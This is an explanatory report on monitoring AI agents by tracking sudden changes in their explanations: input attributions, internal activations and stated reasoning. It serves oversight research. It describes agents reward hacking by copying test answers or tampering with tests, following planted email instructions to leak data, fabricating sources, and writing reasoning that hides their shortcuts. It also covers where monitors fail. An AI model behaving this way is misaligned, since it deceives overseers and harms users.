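# Explanation consistency along agent trajectories as a monitoring signal

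## Agents, steps and the idea of watching for sudden changes

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly reasoning, acting through software tools and reading the results. A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent repairing a broken program will open files, edit them, run the tests and read the error messages, sometimes for hours, before anyone looks at the outcome. It can do damage along the way, so the people responsible for it want to detect problems during the run. One proposed way to do this is to check whether the agent's explanations stay consistent. At every step, a monitor records some account of why the agent acted as it did, and treats a sudden change in that account as a possible sign of a fault, a change of goal or deception.

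### Steps, trajectories and the limits of reading

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent by its equipment: an AI system with tools that let it run code, call other programs or message other agents. For what such a system does over time, the notation of Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, is convenient. At step $t$ the agent writes a thought $r_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment. One such triple, written $x_t$ for short, is a step. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one run, starting from an instruction $I$:

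$$T = (I, x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n).$$

Suppose a coding agent spends 40 steps on a program whose tests fail. For 23 steps it reads the source code, guesses what the bug is and tries repairs that don't work. At step 24 it finds a file with the answers that the tests expect, and at step 25 it begins to copy them into the program. The tests will now pass even though the program is still broken. Researchers call this reward hacking.

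The example run is invented, but real agents behave this way. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight frontier models nine programming problems with defective tests, and the agents hacked in 85 of 360 runs (23.6%). In 50 of those runs they wrote canned answers into the program, and in the other 35 they tampered with the test files. Gomez kept only models that had hacked in at least 8% of screening runs, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate for agents in general. On problems with sound tests, the rate fell close to zero. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists similar tricks, such as code that branches on the names of visible test cases. Under Gomez's definition, the agent in the example hacks only when it copies from the file, not when it reads it at step 24.

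A reviewer could read a run of 40 steps, but many real runs are far longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single research task on which the main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents. The run produced almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the sub-agents' work accounted for 89% of them. Even runs of moderate length take a long time to review. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), reviewers spent 212.5 hours on 850 pairings of an instruction with a recorded computer session, in a collection with a median length of 121 steps. They took an average of fifteen minutes per pairing to decide whether the session satisfied the instruction. At that pace, a company with 10,000 runs a day would need 2,500 hours of reading a day. Language models can do some of the judging, but the best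 judge tested in *AgentHorizon* reached 80.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on valid and on invalid sessions) on the harder part of the collection, and it accepted only 71.8% of the valid sessions.

Approving each action in advance does not scale either. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from checking everything to stepping in when something looked wrong, which depends on having a good cue. Checks on single actions are a weak cue because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon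 models* (2026) points out.

### Three ways to explain a step

An explanation of a conventional classifier accounts for one output. For agents, *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) frames the question as why the agent took this action now, given its other options and everything it had seen so far. Monitors can use three kinds of answer.

An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to an action. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) describes the aim as ranking the earlier components of a trajectory by their contribution to a given behaviour. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, obtain such scores by replay. They cut the history into components $C_1, C_2, \dots$ (a user's message, a tool's output, a retrieved memory), reveal them to the model one at a time, and after each one compute how probable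 the model finds the action $a$ that the agent in fact took. The score of component $i$ is the gain

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1}).$$

In one of their cases, a customer asks about a late parcel and the agent issues a refund. The scores point to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. In the coding run, the source code and error messages might score highest through step 24, and the answer file from step 25.

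The second kind of explanation comes from inside the model. Each layer computes an activation, a vector of numbers, at every token. A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept, and a sparse autoencoder is a trained network that rewrites an activation as a small number of active features. Applying it at every step produces a running list of active concepts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) builds such lists for robot controllers. When the gripper is about to close on a black bowl, particular features turn on at the positions where the controller outputs its next movement. In the coding run, features for debugging might be replaced by features for test answers or shortcuts, if the autoencoder has learned such features. A probe, a small classifier, reads only one property from the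 activations, chosen in advance.

Stated reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is the text that the agent writes before it acts. It is the easiest explanation to obtain, and people can read it without special tools. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. To measure change in the text, a monitor must first convert it to numbers. *Recursive Governance* (2026) does this with a sentence-embedding model, which maps text to a vector so that passages of similar meaning lie close together. At step 25, the coding agent's text might shift from the bug to the expected outputs, or it might go on describing a repair.

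That last possibility is a failure of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the action. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this precisely for stated reasoning, which is faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the reasoning and unfaithful if the prompt also influences the answer directly, by a shortcut that the text leaves out. Such shortcuts are common. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result that when reasoning models rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time. Internal signals don't depend on self-report, but a probe may pick up a pattern that accompanies a behaviour without causing it.

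### The hypothesis

The idea under test has two halves. If the reasons behind an agent's actions change, the explanations of its steps change too, and they change by more than they do in ordinary work. In symbols, let $e_t$ be the explanation of step $t$ and $d$ some measure of distance between explanations. The hypothesis is that

$$S_t = d(e_t, e_{t-1})$$

tends to be larger at steps where the agent's reasons have changed than at steps where they have not. A monitor may also measure the distance to a longer record of past behaviour in place of the preceding step.

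Most of the difficulty is in the second half of the hypothesis. When an agent stops reading code and starts editing it, it draws on different inputs, activates different features and writes different sentences, even though its goal is the same. An honest agent might also open the answer file, to see what format the tests require. Sudden changes of explanation will therefore occur in harmless runs, and the hypothesis is useful only if the harmful changes can be distinguished from the harmless ones. Either half can fail on its own, and if an agent intended to cheat from step 1, there is no change of reasons to detect.

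The idea of watching for changes in a model's explanations is older than language-model agents. *Explanation Shift* (2023) argued that, for ordinary machine-learning models, changed explanations are a better sign of changed behaviour than changed inputs or predictions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) found that the approach detected shifts in input data better than the best rival methods, but left open whether it is useful for language tasks. Both compare one set of data with another, not one step of a run with the next. *Get my drift?* (2024) is closer to step-by-step monitoring, though it makes only one before-and-after comparison. It records a language model's activations after the model has read the user's task and again after it has also read some outside text, and uses the difference to detect instructions that an attacker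 has planted in that text.

### From an explanation to an alarm

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes a general approach to automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls in a person. A monitor based on explanations does this in five stages.

1. It records an explanation of each step, for instance the ten features most active when the agent chose its action.
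2. It computes a score, such as the share of those ten that were not on the list one step earlier.
3. It compares the score with a baseline, the record of normal behaviour. This may come from earlier steps of the same run or from other runs on similar tasks.
4. It raises an alarm if the score satisfies some rule, in the simplest case if it exceeds a fixed threshold.
5. Someone, or some program, decides what to do.

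The last stage differs between systems. Liu and colleagues' system checks the trajectory at fixed intervals, stops the agent before its next step if it finds an anomaly, and returns it to its state just before the error so it can try again. OpenAI's monitor for a long-running internal model pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Both systems examine the trajectory as a whole rather than comparing explanations between steps. They are evidence that the later stages are practical, but they don't test whether explanation shifts would be a useful input to those stages.

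At the second stage, a designer has to choose between two kinds of score, and what much of the published evidence shows depends on which one the researchers chose. A shift score measures how much the explanation changed from an earlier step or a baseline. A level score measures how strongly a signal is present at one step, regardless of earlier steps. For example, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features to produce a level score, an estimate of how likely it is that a model is reward hacking as it writes. The classifier's success would show that reward hacking is detectable in the activations, but not whether the signal appears suddenly.

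Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a case in which the two scores would differ. It tracks a direction in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to the concept "desperate" while the model works on a coding task with an impossible time limit. The signal was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheating solution had passed the tests. Suppose the values had been 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2 (invented numbers that follow this description). A level score peaks when the model considers cheating. A shift score stays at 0.1 during the slow climb, jumps to 0.5 at the spike, and reaches its maximum of 0.7 when the signal falls, after the model has already cheated. A monitor that counts only rises avoids this last alarm, but its designers must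 know beforehand which direction of change is bad. Artificially strengthening the "desperate" signal made the model cheat more, in some cases with reasoning that read as composed and methodical, so a monitor of the text alone could have missed the signal in the activations.

A shift score, unlike a level score, is meant to show when something changed. Locating a fault is harder than detecting one, even for ordinary task failures. Liu and colleagues' detector found 82% of the anomalous trajectories in their test set, where the errors were mostly artificial, but scored only 54% on a strict measure that required it to identify the right step and describe the error. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied mathematical reasoning without tools, and none of its single probes located the fatal step more accurately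 than a rule based only on the length of the text.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a monitor gives each of six trajectories one score. The two harmful trajectories score 0.9 and 0.5, and the four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the alarm threshold at 0.8, the monitor flags one of the two harmful trajectories and none of the harmless ones. Its detection rate, the share of harmful trajectories that trigger an alarm, is 50%, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless trajectories that trigger one, is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises the detection rate to 100% and the false-alarm rate to 25%.

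AUROC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold, as the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here the harmful run has the higher score in seven of the eight pairs of a harmful and a harmless run, which gives 0.875. The same measure works for any two groups. Subhnil and colleagues used a probe that estimated whether a model's answer was correct, and compared wrong answers where a single step had put the right answer out of reach with wrong answers where it had stayed within reach throughout. The AUROC was 0.76, meaning the probe tended to rate the first kind as more likely to be correct. A probe with a different training design, on the same internal states, scored 0.40, so it tended to rate the second kind higher.

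A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret unless it is stated per step or per trajectory. If every step of a harmless 40-step run has an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, about 33% of such runs will produce at least one. The false-alarm rate is then 1% per step and 33% per trajectory. The detection delay is the number of steps between the real change and the alarm. If the coding agent begins to copy at step 25 and the alarm comes at step 28, the agent has had three steps to write the answers into the program. The base rate, meaning how common the harmful event is among all trajectories, is not part of these measures, but it affects how many of the alarms that reach a reviewer are real.

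## Changes in which inputs drive each action

Attribution is the only kind of explanation that companies already monitor for sudden changes, and they do so for prediction models rather than agents. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial service that raises an alert when the inputs behind a deployed model's predictions change their order of importance. To do the same for an agent, a monitor needs attributions for every step and a way to compare them between consecutive steps. Existing methods for producing attributions vary in accuracy. Comparing them raises a problem that prediction models don't have, because an agent's set of inputs changes at every step.

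### Tracing an action to its context

By the middle of a run, an agent's context contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request, memories from earlier sessions, tool outputs, and the agent's own earlier thoughts and actions. The replay method of Qian and colleagues treats each of these pieces as a component and scores it by its gain, the rise in the action's log-probability when that component is added to the context.

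Take step 25 of the coding run, where the agent writes the first copied answer into the program, with invented probabilities. With only the system prompt in view, the model gives that edit a probability of 0.001. The user's request raises it to 0.002, the source code to 0.004, and the answer file to 0.8. The gains, in natural logarithms, are

$$\ln\frac{0.002}{0.001} = 0.69, \qquad \ln\frac{0.004}{0.002} = 0.69, \qquad \ln\frac{0.8}{0.004} = 5.30.$$

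The gains add up to the total rise of 6.68 because the intermediate terms cancel, and the answer file accounts for 79% of that rise. A component can also lower the probability, as a warning not to touch the tests might, so a monitor that works with shares needs a rule for negative gains.

The order of events affects the scores. If the same fact appears twice, the first appearance gets the credit and the second gets almost none. Leave-one-out attribution, the main alternative, deletes one component from the full context and measures how far the probability of the action falls. It may give a repeated fact no credit in either place, because deleting one copy leaves the other. The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because the first measures what a component added when it arrived, while leave-one-out measures whether the action would still be likely without it.

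Qian and colleagues then rank individual sentences within the highest-scoring components. A sentence scores well if removing it makes the action less likely and if the sentence alone is largely enough to produce the action. In one case, a user asks an assistant to read an email containing planted instructions, and the assistant sends private address data to a stranger. The method picks out the email among the components, and the planted instructions within the email. In another case, which involves no attacker, an assistant set up to discourage expensive purchases recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest score goes to an earlier message in which the user reported that a costly laptop had paid for itself.

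Replay takes a lot of compute if a monitor does it at every step. With one action and one observation per step, the $n$-th action has $2n-1$ components before it, so a run of $N$ steps needs $N^2$ scorings in total, or 1,600 for the 40-step coding run.

### How often the attributions are right

The usual measure is Hit@1, the share of cases in which the method ranks the correct item first. Qian and colleagues report a Hit@1 of 93.75% for sentences, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out. The test used only eight trajectories, all produced by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and seven of them were designed for the test. Five annotators marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to the action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The 93.75% figure also applies only within components that the method had already selected. A monitor would track which components the method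 selects, and the evidence that it selects the right ones comes from the case studies.

Two later benchmarks did score components, and the results were much lower. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, published in August 2026, labels one primary cause for a chosen behaviour in each of 1,351 trajectories, many of which contain attacks. The behaviours are ordinary task actions, unsafe actions, and refusals to do something unsafe. Hit@1 on the 1,349 evaluated trajectories was as follows.

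| Behaviour | Trajectories | Replay | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action in service of the task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Leave-one-out is more accurate overall, but replay is clearly better on ordinary actions, which make up most of a monitor's input. Both methods become less accurate as the distance between cause and action grows. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the labelled cause in 85.2% of cases when it came directly before the action and in 36.8% when anything lay between them. These trajectories are short, averaging 7 to 22 components depending on the subset, so accuracy over hundreds of steps could well be lower.

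A month later, in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) objected to the idea that an action has a single cause. When an airline's agent cancels a reservation, the company's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while an earlier message explains how it got the reservation number. Their benchmark, A3Bench, therefore pairs each action with a question, such as which policy permitted it or where a value came from. It contains 1,396 of these questions.

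Most of the trajectories come from GPT-4.1, whose weights aren't public, so the attribution methods compute their scores with small open models instead. On 1,041 test questions, replay ranked the right source first in 25.9%, 6.5% or 0.1% of cases, depending on which of three small models computed the scores. Neither replay nor leave-one-out takes the question into account, which puts both at a disadvantage, but leave-one-out still reached between 32% and 45%. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues propose a method that does use the question. It measures how sensitive a small model's preference for the real action is to each piece of the context, gives more weight to text related to the question, and combines the rankings of three models, with a fourth model to settle disagreements. This method reached 64.5%, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the trajectory and answered directly.

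Some attribution errors would mislead a monitor. In one run, an agent looks up a customer's postcode at step 12, uses it in an update at step 17, and later uses it again in another update. The method traces the later use to step 17, although the value came from step 12. On questions about the origin of a value, 73% of the method's source errors were of this kind. When an attribution shifts from one copy of a fact to another, the agent's inputs appear to have changed, though it is relying on the same information.

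The labels in all these tests are judgments about the source of an action, made by people or by language models that people checked. An attribution that matches these labels is plausible, but not necessarily faithful to the agent's computation. The gap between plausible and faithful is wider when a small model is used in place of the agent, and Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues state that their traces describe the visible history, not the acting model's internal computation. Two reviewers flagged 17.6% of the A3Bench questions, each because another source was plausible, so some of the error in these benchmarks may come from actions with no single right answer.

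### Putting a number on the change

The service that Nigenda and colleagues describe compares two attributions with normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, a measure that comes from the evaluation of search engines. It takes the scores from a reference period, rearranges them in the order of the new ranking, and gives less weight to each successive place. If $a(f)$ is the reference score of item $f$, and $f'_1, f'_2, \dots, f'_m$ are the items in their new order, then

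$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{a(f'_i)}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

and NDCG is this sum divided by the value it would have if the order had not changed. An unchanged ranking gives 1, and the service raises an alert below 0.9.

For an agent, let the reference scores be 0.6 for the user's request, 0.3 for the system prompt and 0.1 for a tool output. In that order the sum is

$$\frac{0.6}{\log_2 2} + \frac{0.3}{\log_2 3} + \frac{0.1}{\log_2 4} = 0.600 + 0.189 + 0.050 = 0.839.$$

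Now the tool output moves to first place and the other two keep their order:

$$\frac{0.1}{\log_2 2} + \frac{0.6}{\log_2 3} + \frac{0.3}{\log_2 4} = 0.100 + 0.379 + 0.150 = 0.629.$$

NDCG falls from 1 to $0.629/0.839 \approx 0.75$, well below the alert threshold. Swapping the lower two items instead would give 0.97 and trigger no alert. This is intended, because a change at the top of the ranking should count for more than one at the bottom.

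NDCG uses only the order of the new scores, not their values. If the new scores were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool output's influence would have tripled, yet NDCG would stay at 1. If they were 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, the first two items would have swapped places with a gap of only 0.02, but NDCG would drop to 0.87 and trigger the alert. Half the sum of the absolute differences between old and new shares gives the larger redistribution the larger number, with 0.24 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. The alert threshold of 0.9 also needs rethinking, because it was chosen for tabular data with a fixed set of columns, and the usable scale is narrow with these three items, where even a complete reversal only lowers NDCG to 0.70.

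### A list that grows at every step

A credit model takes the same input columns for every applicant, but an agent's context gains at least an action and an observation at each step. The newest item has no reference score because it didn't exist at the previous step. The obvious fix is to give it a reference score of zero. In the example above, if a new tool output then ranks first and the three older items keep their order, NDCG is 0.68, lower than when the old tool output moved to first place.

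That would raise alarms during normal work, because an agent that opens a file and then acts on what it has read will show this pattern repeatedly. In the August benchmark, the labelled cause was the component directly before the behaviour in 511 of the 1,349 cases (38%).

One fix is to group the components by source type. The monitor adds up the scores for each type, such as tool outputs, user messages and memories, and compares the totals, so that the list has the same entries at every step. However, this hides changes within a group. In the coding run, the most important change is the shift in the agent's attention from the source code and error messages to the answer file. These are all tool outputs, so the grouped scores would barely change. The totals can also drift just because the number of tool outputs keeps growing while the system prompt remains one item.

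Grouping inputs by source type works better against planted instructions, where influence shifts from the user to a tool output, but the case studies of Qian and colleagues show that source type is a poor guide to harm. The highest-scoring component was a tool output both when the assistant followed an email's instructions to leak private data and when an agent read a procurement list and correctly added up the costs, as the user had asked. In a third case, the warning sign was that influence stayed on the user's request. An agent searched for a report, failed to find it, claimed to have used alternative sources, and wrote a training manual anyway, making up the content from the request. A monitor that checked only for a shift towards an unexpected source would have missed this.

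Another repair is to compare only the items present at both steps. Suppose that at step 24 the request has a share of 0.30, the source code 0.50 and the error messages 0.20. At step 25 the answer file enters the context with a share of 0.70, and the other three fall to 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05. Without the file, the step-25 shares rescale to 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. The order is the same as at step 24, so NDCG is 1, and the comparison leaves out the item that caused the change. Comparing steps 25 and 26 would include the file, but would still show no change because its share was already high at step 25. This repair works only when an item gains influence after it has been in the context for a while, such as an old memory, or an answer file that the agent reads at step 24 and first uses at step 30.

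A/B comparisons of this sort might work better if the monitor asked the same A3Bench-style question each time: which instruction permits this action? The answer should stay the same through most of an honest run, even as the agent moves from file to file. However, someone has to choose the question beforehand, and the monitor would miss changes that don't affect the answer. No one appears to have tried this method as an alarm.

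A step-to-step monitor also has less data behind each comparison than monitors for prediction services usually do. It compares one explanation with one other, whereas SageMaker's monitor analyses an hour of predictions at a time, so oddities in single explanations tend to average out.

### Lessons from monitoring prediction models

The case for watching attributions comes from studies of tabular data. These mostly use Shapley values, which credit each input with its average contribution over all the orders in which one could reveal the inputs. (Replay uses a single order, the one in which things happened.) *Explanation Shift* includes an example where ordinary checks on each input fail. A model adds two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. As long as the inputs are independent, the Shapley value of the first is simply $x_1$. If they become correlated, with correlation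 $\rho$, and the calculation estimates a missing input from the one it has, the value becomes

$$x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}(x_1 - x_2).$$

When $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, raising the correlation $\rho$ from 0 to 0.8 raises the attribution to $x_1$ from 2 to 2.8. Each input's own distribution stays the same, so a monitor that checks inputs one at a time would not detect the change in correlation that shifted the attributions.

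But the model's output for this pair is 2 in both cases, and it is no worse at its task. The added sensitivity is to a change in the data, which may or may not matter. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* includes a case where the attributions shift while the distribution of predictions stays identical. This can happen if one input to the adding model rises by five and the other falls by five, since the attributions move in opposite directions and the prediction doesn't change.

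Later experiments in *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) found mismatches in both directions between changes in Shapley rankings and changes in performance when noise was added to test data. For a random forest trained on household spending data, one kind of noise left only 20% of the top ten features in their old positions, while AUROC fell only from 0.870 to 0.866. On synthetic data with another kind of noise, the top five features kept their order while AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.846. In criminal-justice records, noise in age and race raised the false-positive rate for a protected group from 38% to 70%. Age was not among the five most important features before or after, so someone watching only those five would have missed it.

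In response, Zafar and colleagues propose a framework that combines several signals and calls for an audit if any one of them is triggered. It called for an audit in all 22 of their test conditions, including those where performance hardly changed. They acknowledge the risk of false alarms and leave tests on harmless cases to future work.

In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), Decker, Koebler and colleagues tested whether the pixels whose attributions change most are also the ones responsible for the loss of performance. They corrupted images from four collections in eight ways, such as fog or specks on the lens, and compared each image's Shapley values with those of its clean counterpart. The correlation between the attribution change and the real effect on performance ranged from −0.01 to 0.32 and was close to zero for most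 corruptions. Their method, which directly estimates how each region's change affects the model's error, produced correlations between 0.25 and 0.82.

These results support treating an attribution shift as at most a sign that the model is now using different information. They give little reason to treat a shift as harmful or stability as safe. They are also hard to apply to agents, because the studies judge success by accuracy, and an agent's goal can change without affecting its accuracy. Agent runs do resemble these studies in that the model's weights normally stay fixed while its inputs change. An attribution shift can therefore reveal that something in the context has gained influence. The method cannot assign credit to an aim the model acquired in training, because that aim has no component of its own.

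### Near-identical inputs, different attributions

All of this assumes that attributions stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, but they often don't. In 2017 Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could alter which pixels were marked as important without altering the classifier's answer. A year later David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola found that popular methods could explain nearly identical inputs very differently. Decker and colleagues cite this sensitivity as a reason not to trust attributions computed on shifted data. Zafar and colleagues left out LIME, a widely used method that explains a prediction from random variations of its input, because they could not have told whether a change in LIME's explanations came from the data or from the random sampling.

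In the recent benchmarks of language-model agents, attributions show a related instability, varying with the method and the scoring model. On refusals in the August benchmark, leave-one-out was right in 69.7% of cases and replay in 15.4%, so the two methods must have ranked different components first in at least 54% of cases. On A3Bench, replay's score fell from 25.9% to 0.1% when one small scoring model replaced another, with the same trajectories and formula. Neither benchmark includes a test in which the context is slightly reworded and the attribution repeated, which would be the closest equivalent of the early image experiments.

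Errors of this size matter more for a shift score than for a level score, because a shift score combines the errors of two attributions. If errors at successive steps were independent, a method that is right 53.7% of the time would get exactly one of two neighbouring steps wrong about half the time, and so report a change in the leading cause where there was none. In practice, errors probably persist from one step to the next, which would lower that rate, but nobody has measured by how much.

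### Attribution alarms for agents

A literature search found no study that tests step-to-step attribution shift as an alarm for agents. The nearest is *DriftGuard* (November 2026), which monitors the influence of stored memories while an agent runs. It intervenes on a memory to estimate its effect on the agent's next action. Any change in the choice of tool, the details passed to the tool (such as the recipient of a message), or the order or form of execution counts as action drift. Since a changed plan may be harmless, the method also estimates the memory's effect on security and task success over the rest of the run, and combines this with action drift into one score. *DriftGuard* measures how far a memory moves the agent's behaviour, but doesn't compare the attribution of one step with that of the step before.

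Other defences apply attribution to single steps. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* cites two, CausalArmor and AttriGuard, which target instructions hidden in material the agent reads. AttriGuard, as Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues describe it, attributes each tool call either to the user's intent or to untrusted content. In this report's terms that is a level score, because a call that stems from untrusted content is suspect whatever drove the previous call. This is arguably the better design for planted instructions, since it doesn't compare a step with earlier ones and so avoids the problem of the growing list.

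The existing benchmarks can't show whether a shift score would add anything. They include attributions only for selected actions, and in most trajectories for only one. Testing the alarm would require attributions for every step, both in runs where someone has marked the point at which the agent's reasons changed and in similar harmless runs.

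## Changes in the model's internal activations between steps

An activation vector has the same number of entries at every step, so a monitor can subtract one step's vector from the next step's even when new files or messages have arrived in between. Attributions are harder to compare because the list of inputs they score keeps growing. However, the entries in an activation vector have no labels. Researchers can translate activations into named features or short descriptions, but the simplest measures use the raw numbers and show only how much the activation changed.

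### Measuring the movement

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, use two measures of the movement between neighbouring activations $h_t$ and $h_{t+1}$. Cosine displacement measures a change of direction:

$$d_{\cos}(h_t, h_{t+1}) = 1 - \frac{h_t \cdot h_{t+1}}{\|h_t\|\,\|h_{t+1}\|}.$$

It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. Relative displacement is the distance between the vectors as a share of the first one's length:

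$$d_{\text{rel}}(h_t, h_{t+1}) = \frac{\|h_{t+1} - h_t\|}{\|h_t\| + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A third measure, path efficiency, describes a whole run of $T$ steps. It divides the distance between the first and last activations by the total distance travelled:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\|h_T - h_1\|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \|h_{t+1} - h_t\|}.$$

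Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Let $h_1 = (3, 4)$, $h_2 = (6, 8)$ and $h_3 = (10, 0)$, with lengths 5, 10 and 10. The first move doubles the vector without turning it, so the cosine displacement is 0 and the relative displacement is $5/5 = 1$. The second move turns the vector and keeps its length, so the cosine displacement is $1 - 60/100 = 0.4$ and the relative displacement is $8.94/10 = 0.89$. The second move is larger by cosine displacement but smaller by relative displacement, so the choice of measure alone can decide which step sets off an alarm. The path efficiency over both moves is $8.06/(5 + 8.94) = 0.58$.

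Path efficiency may partly reflect the length of a run, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is going round in circles. If each step's activation landed at a random point in a space with thousands of dimensions, every pair of points would tend to be about equally far apart. The efficiency of a run of $T$ steps would then be about $1/(T-1)$, which is 0.5 for three steps and 0.11 for ten.

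### Choices that change the result

Anyone building a monitor on activations must first choose which layer to read. In *Get my drift?*, a probe for planted instructions in Llama-3 70B had an AUROC of 0.668 at the first layer, 0.994 at layers 15 and 31, and 0.933 at the last. The best layer also varies between models. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the strongest signal at layer 2 of 32 in one Qwen3.5 model and at layer 18 of 64 in a larger one. They recommend trying every layer on a small labelled set. That works for a known attack, but people building a monitor for unexpected changes have no labelled examples to test the layers on.

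Token position matters because an activation depends on the model's place in the text as well as on the task. Dong and colleagues got the best results near the marker that opens the agent's turn, and weaker ones once the agent had written its tool call. The change in activations between the end of a tool's output and the end of a command includes both any change of purpose and the ordinary difference between reading and acting. Comparing the same position in successive steps removes some of that ordinary difference.

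A monitor can also pool, or average, the activations of several tokens. This smooths out oddities but dilutes short signals. If only ten of 200 tokens shift by some amount, the average shifts by a twentieth of that amount. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) average over the last ten tokens of a step to detect agents that loop, drift or get stuck. Their best AUROC, 0.840, comes from 35 examples with approximate labels, so it is weak evidence about whether ten is a good number.

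The activations at each step can be compared with those at the previous step or at the start of the task. If the coding agent starts copying answers at step 25 and continues to step 40, a comparison with the previous step may show one jump and then very little. The difference from the start of the task could stay high throughout, which gives a monitor more than one chance to detect the copying. But activations also move away from their starting point in honest runs, as the context fills with code and error messages, so the monitor has to account for how much change is normal.

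### Before and after reading outside text

Much of this work originates from *Get my drift?*, which compares the model's activations with those at the start of the task. The researchers took a user's request, such as a question about a Wikipedia passage, and hid a second task in the passage in half of the cases. They then used logistic regression to distinguish clean passages from poisoned ones, based on the difference between the last token's activation before and after the passage.

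The extra tasks in the training examples were all harmless, but the test examples included malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The classifier still reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at its best layer in all six models, which ranged from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. On a harder private collection with long documents, several languages and tool use, the AUROC for one model was 0.934, and retraining the classifier on similar data raised it to 0.989.

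A second version of the method learns how to measure the distance between the two activations. For Mixtral 8x7B, the average distance was 0.55 for clean passages and 1.57 for poisoned ones. When the researchers fed in a passage word by word, the distance began to rise where the planted instruction started and kept rising as the model processed more of it. This is good evidence that activations can reflect a change in the context as soon as it appears.

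The activation distances are weaker evidence that the model's goal has changed, because they were about the same whether or not the model went on to carry out the planted task. They also rose when the task was to summarise harmless ChatGPT conversations, which are full of instructions to somebody else. The average distance was then 1.15, more than halfway from the clean value to the poisoned one. It fell to 0.54 when the prompt stressed that the model must ignore any instructions in the conversation. The signal therefore seems to follow what the model treats as an instruction, and an agent with an ordinary prompt could set off an alarm just by reading a chat log.

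One control helps rule out the possibility that the probe reacts to any change of topic or any question. The researchers compared direct commands to answer a question with the same question included as a natural part of the passage. Probes on two early layers did little better than chance, at 0.62 and 0.58, while probes on later layers reached 0.99. Even so, the researchers say it is unclear whether the activations capture the meaning of a task or something else, such as grammatical structure.

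### Planted instructions in real agent runs

An agent that calls tools for many turns is very different from a model answering a question about a passage. Dong and colleagues came closer to that setting by using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails, web pages and other data that an agent reads. They trained a probe on the activation just before the agent responds, without subtracting an earlier activation. They trained it on 8 combinations of environment, attack and agent instructions, and their strictest test used 16 combinations in which all three were new. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because they use the layer that did best on the test itself.

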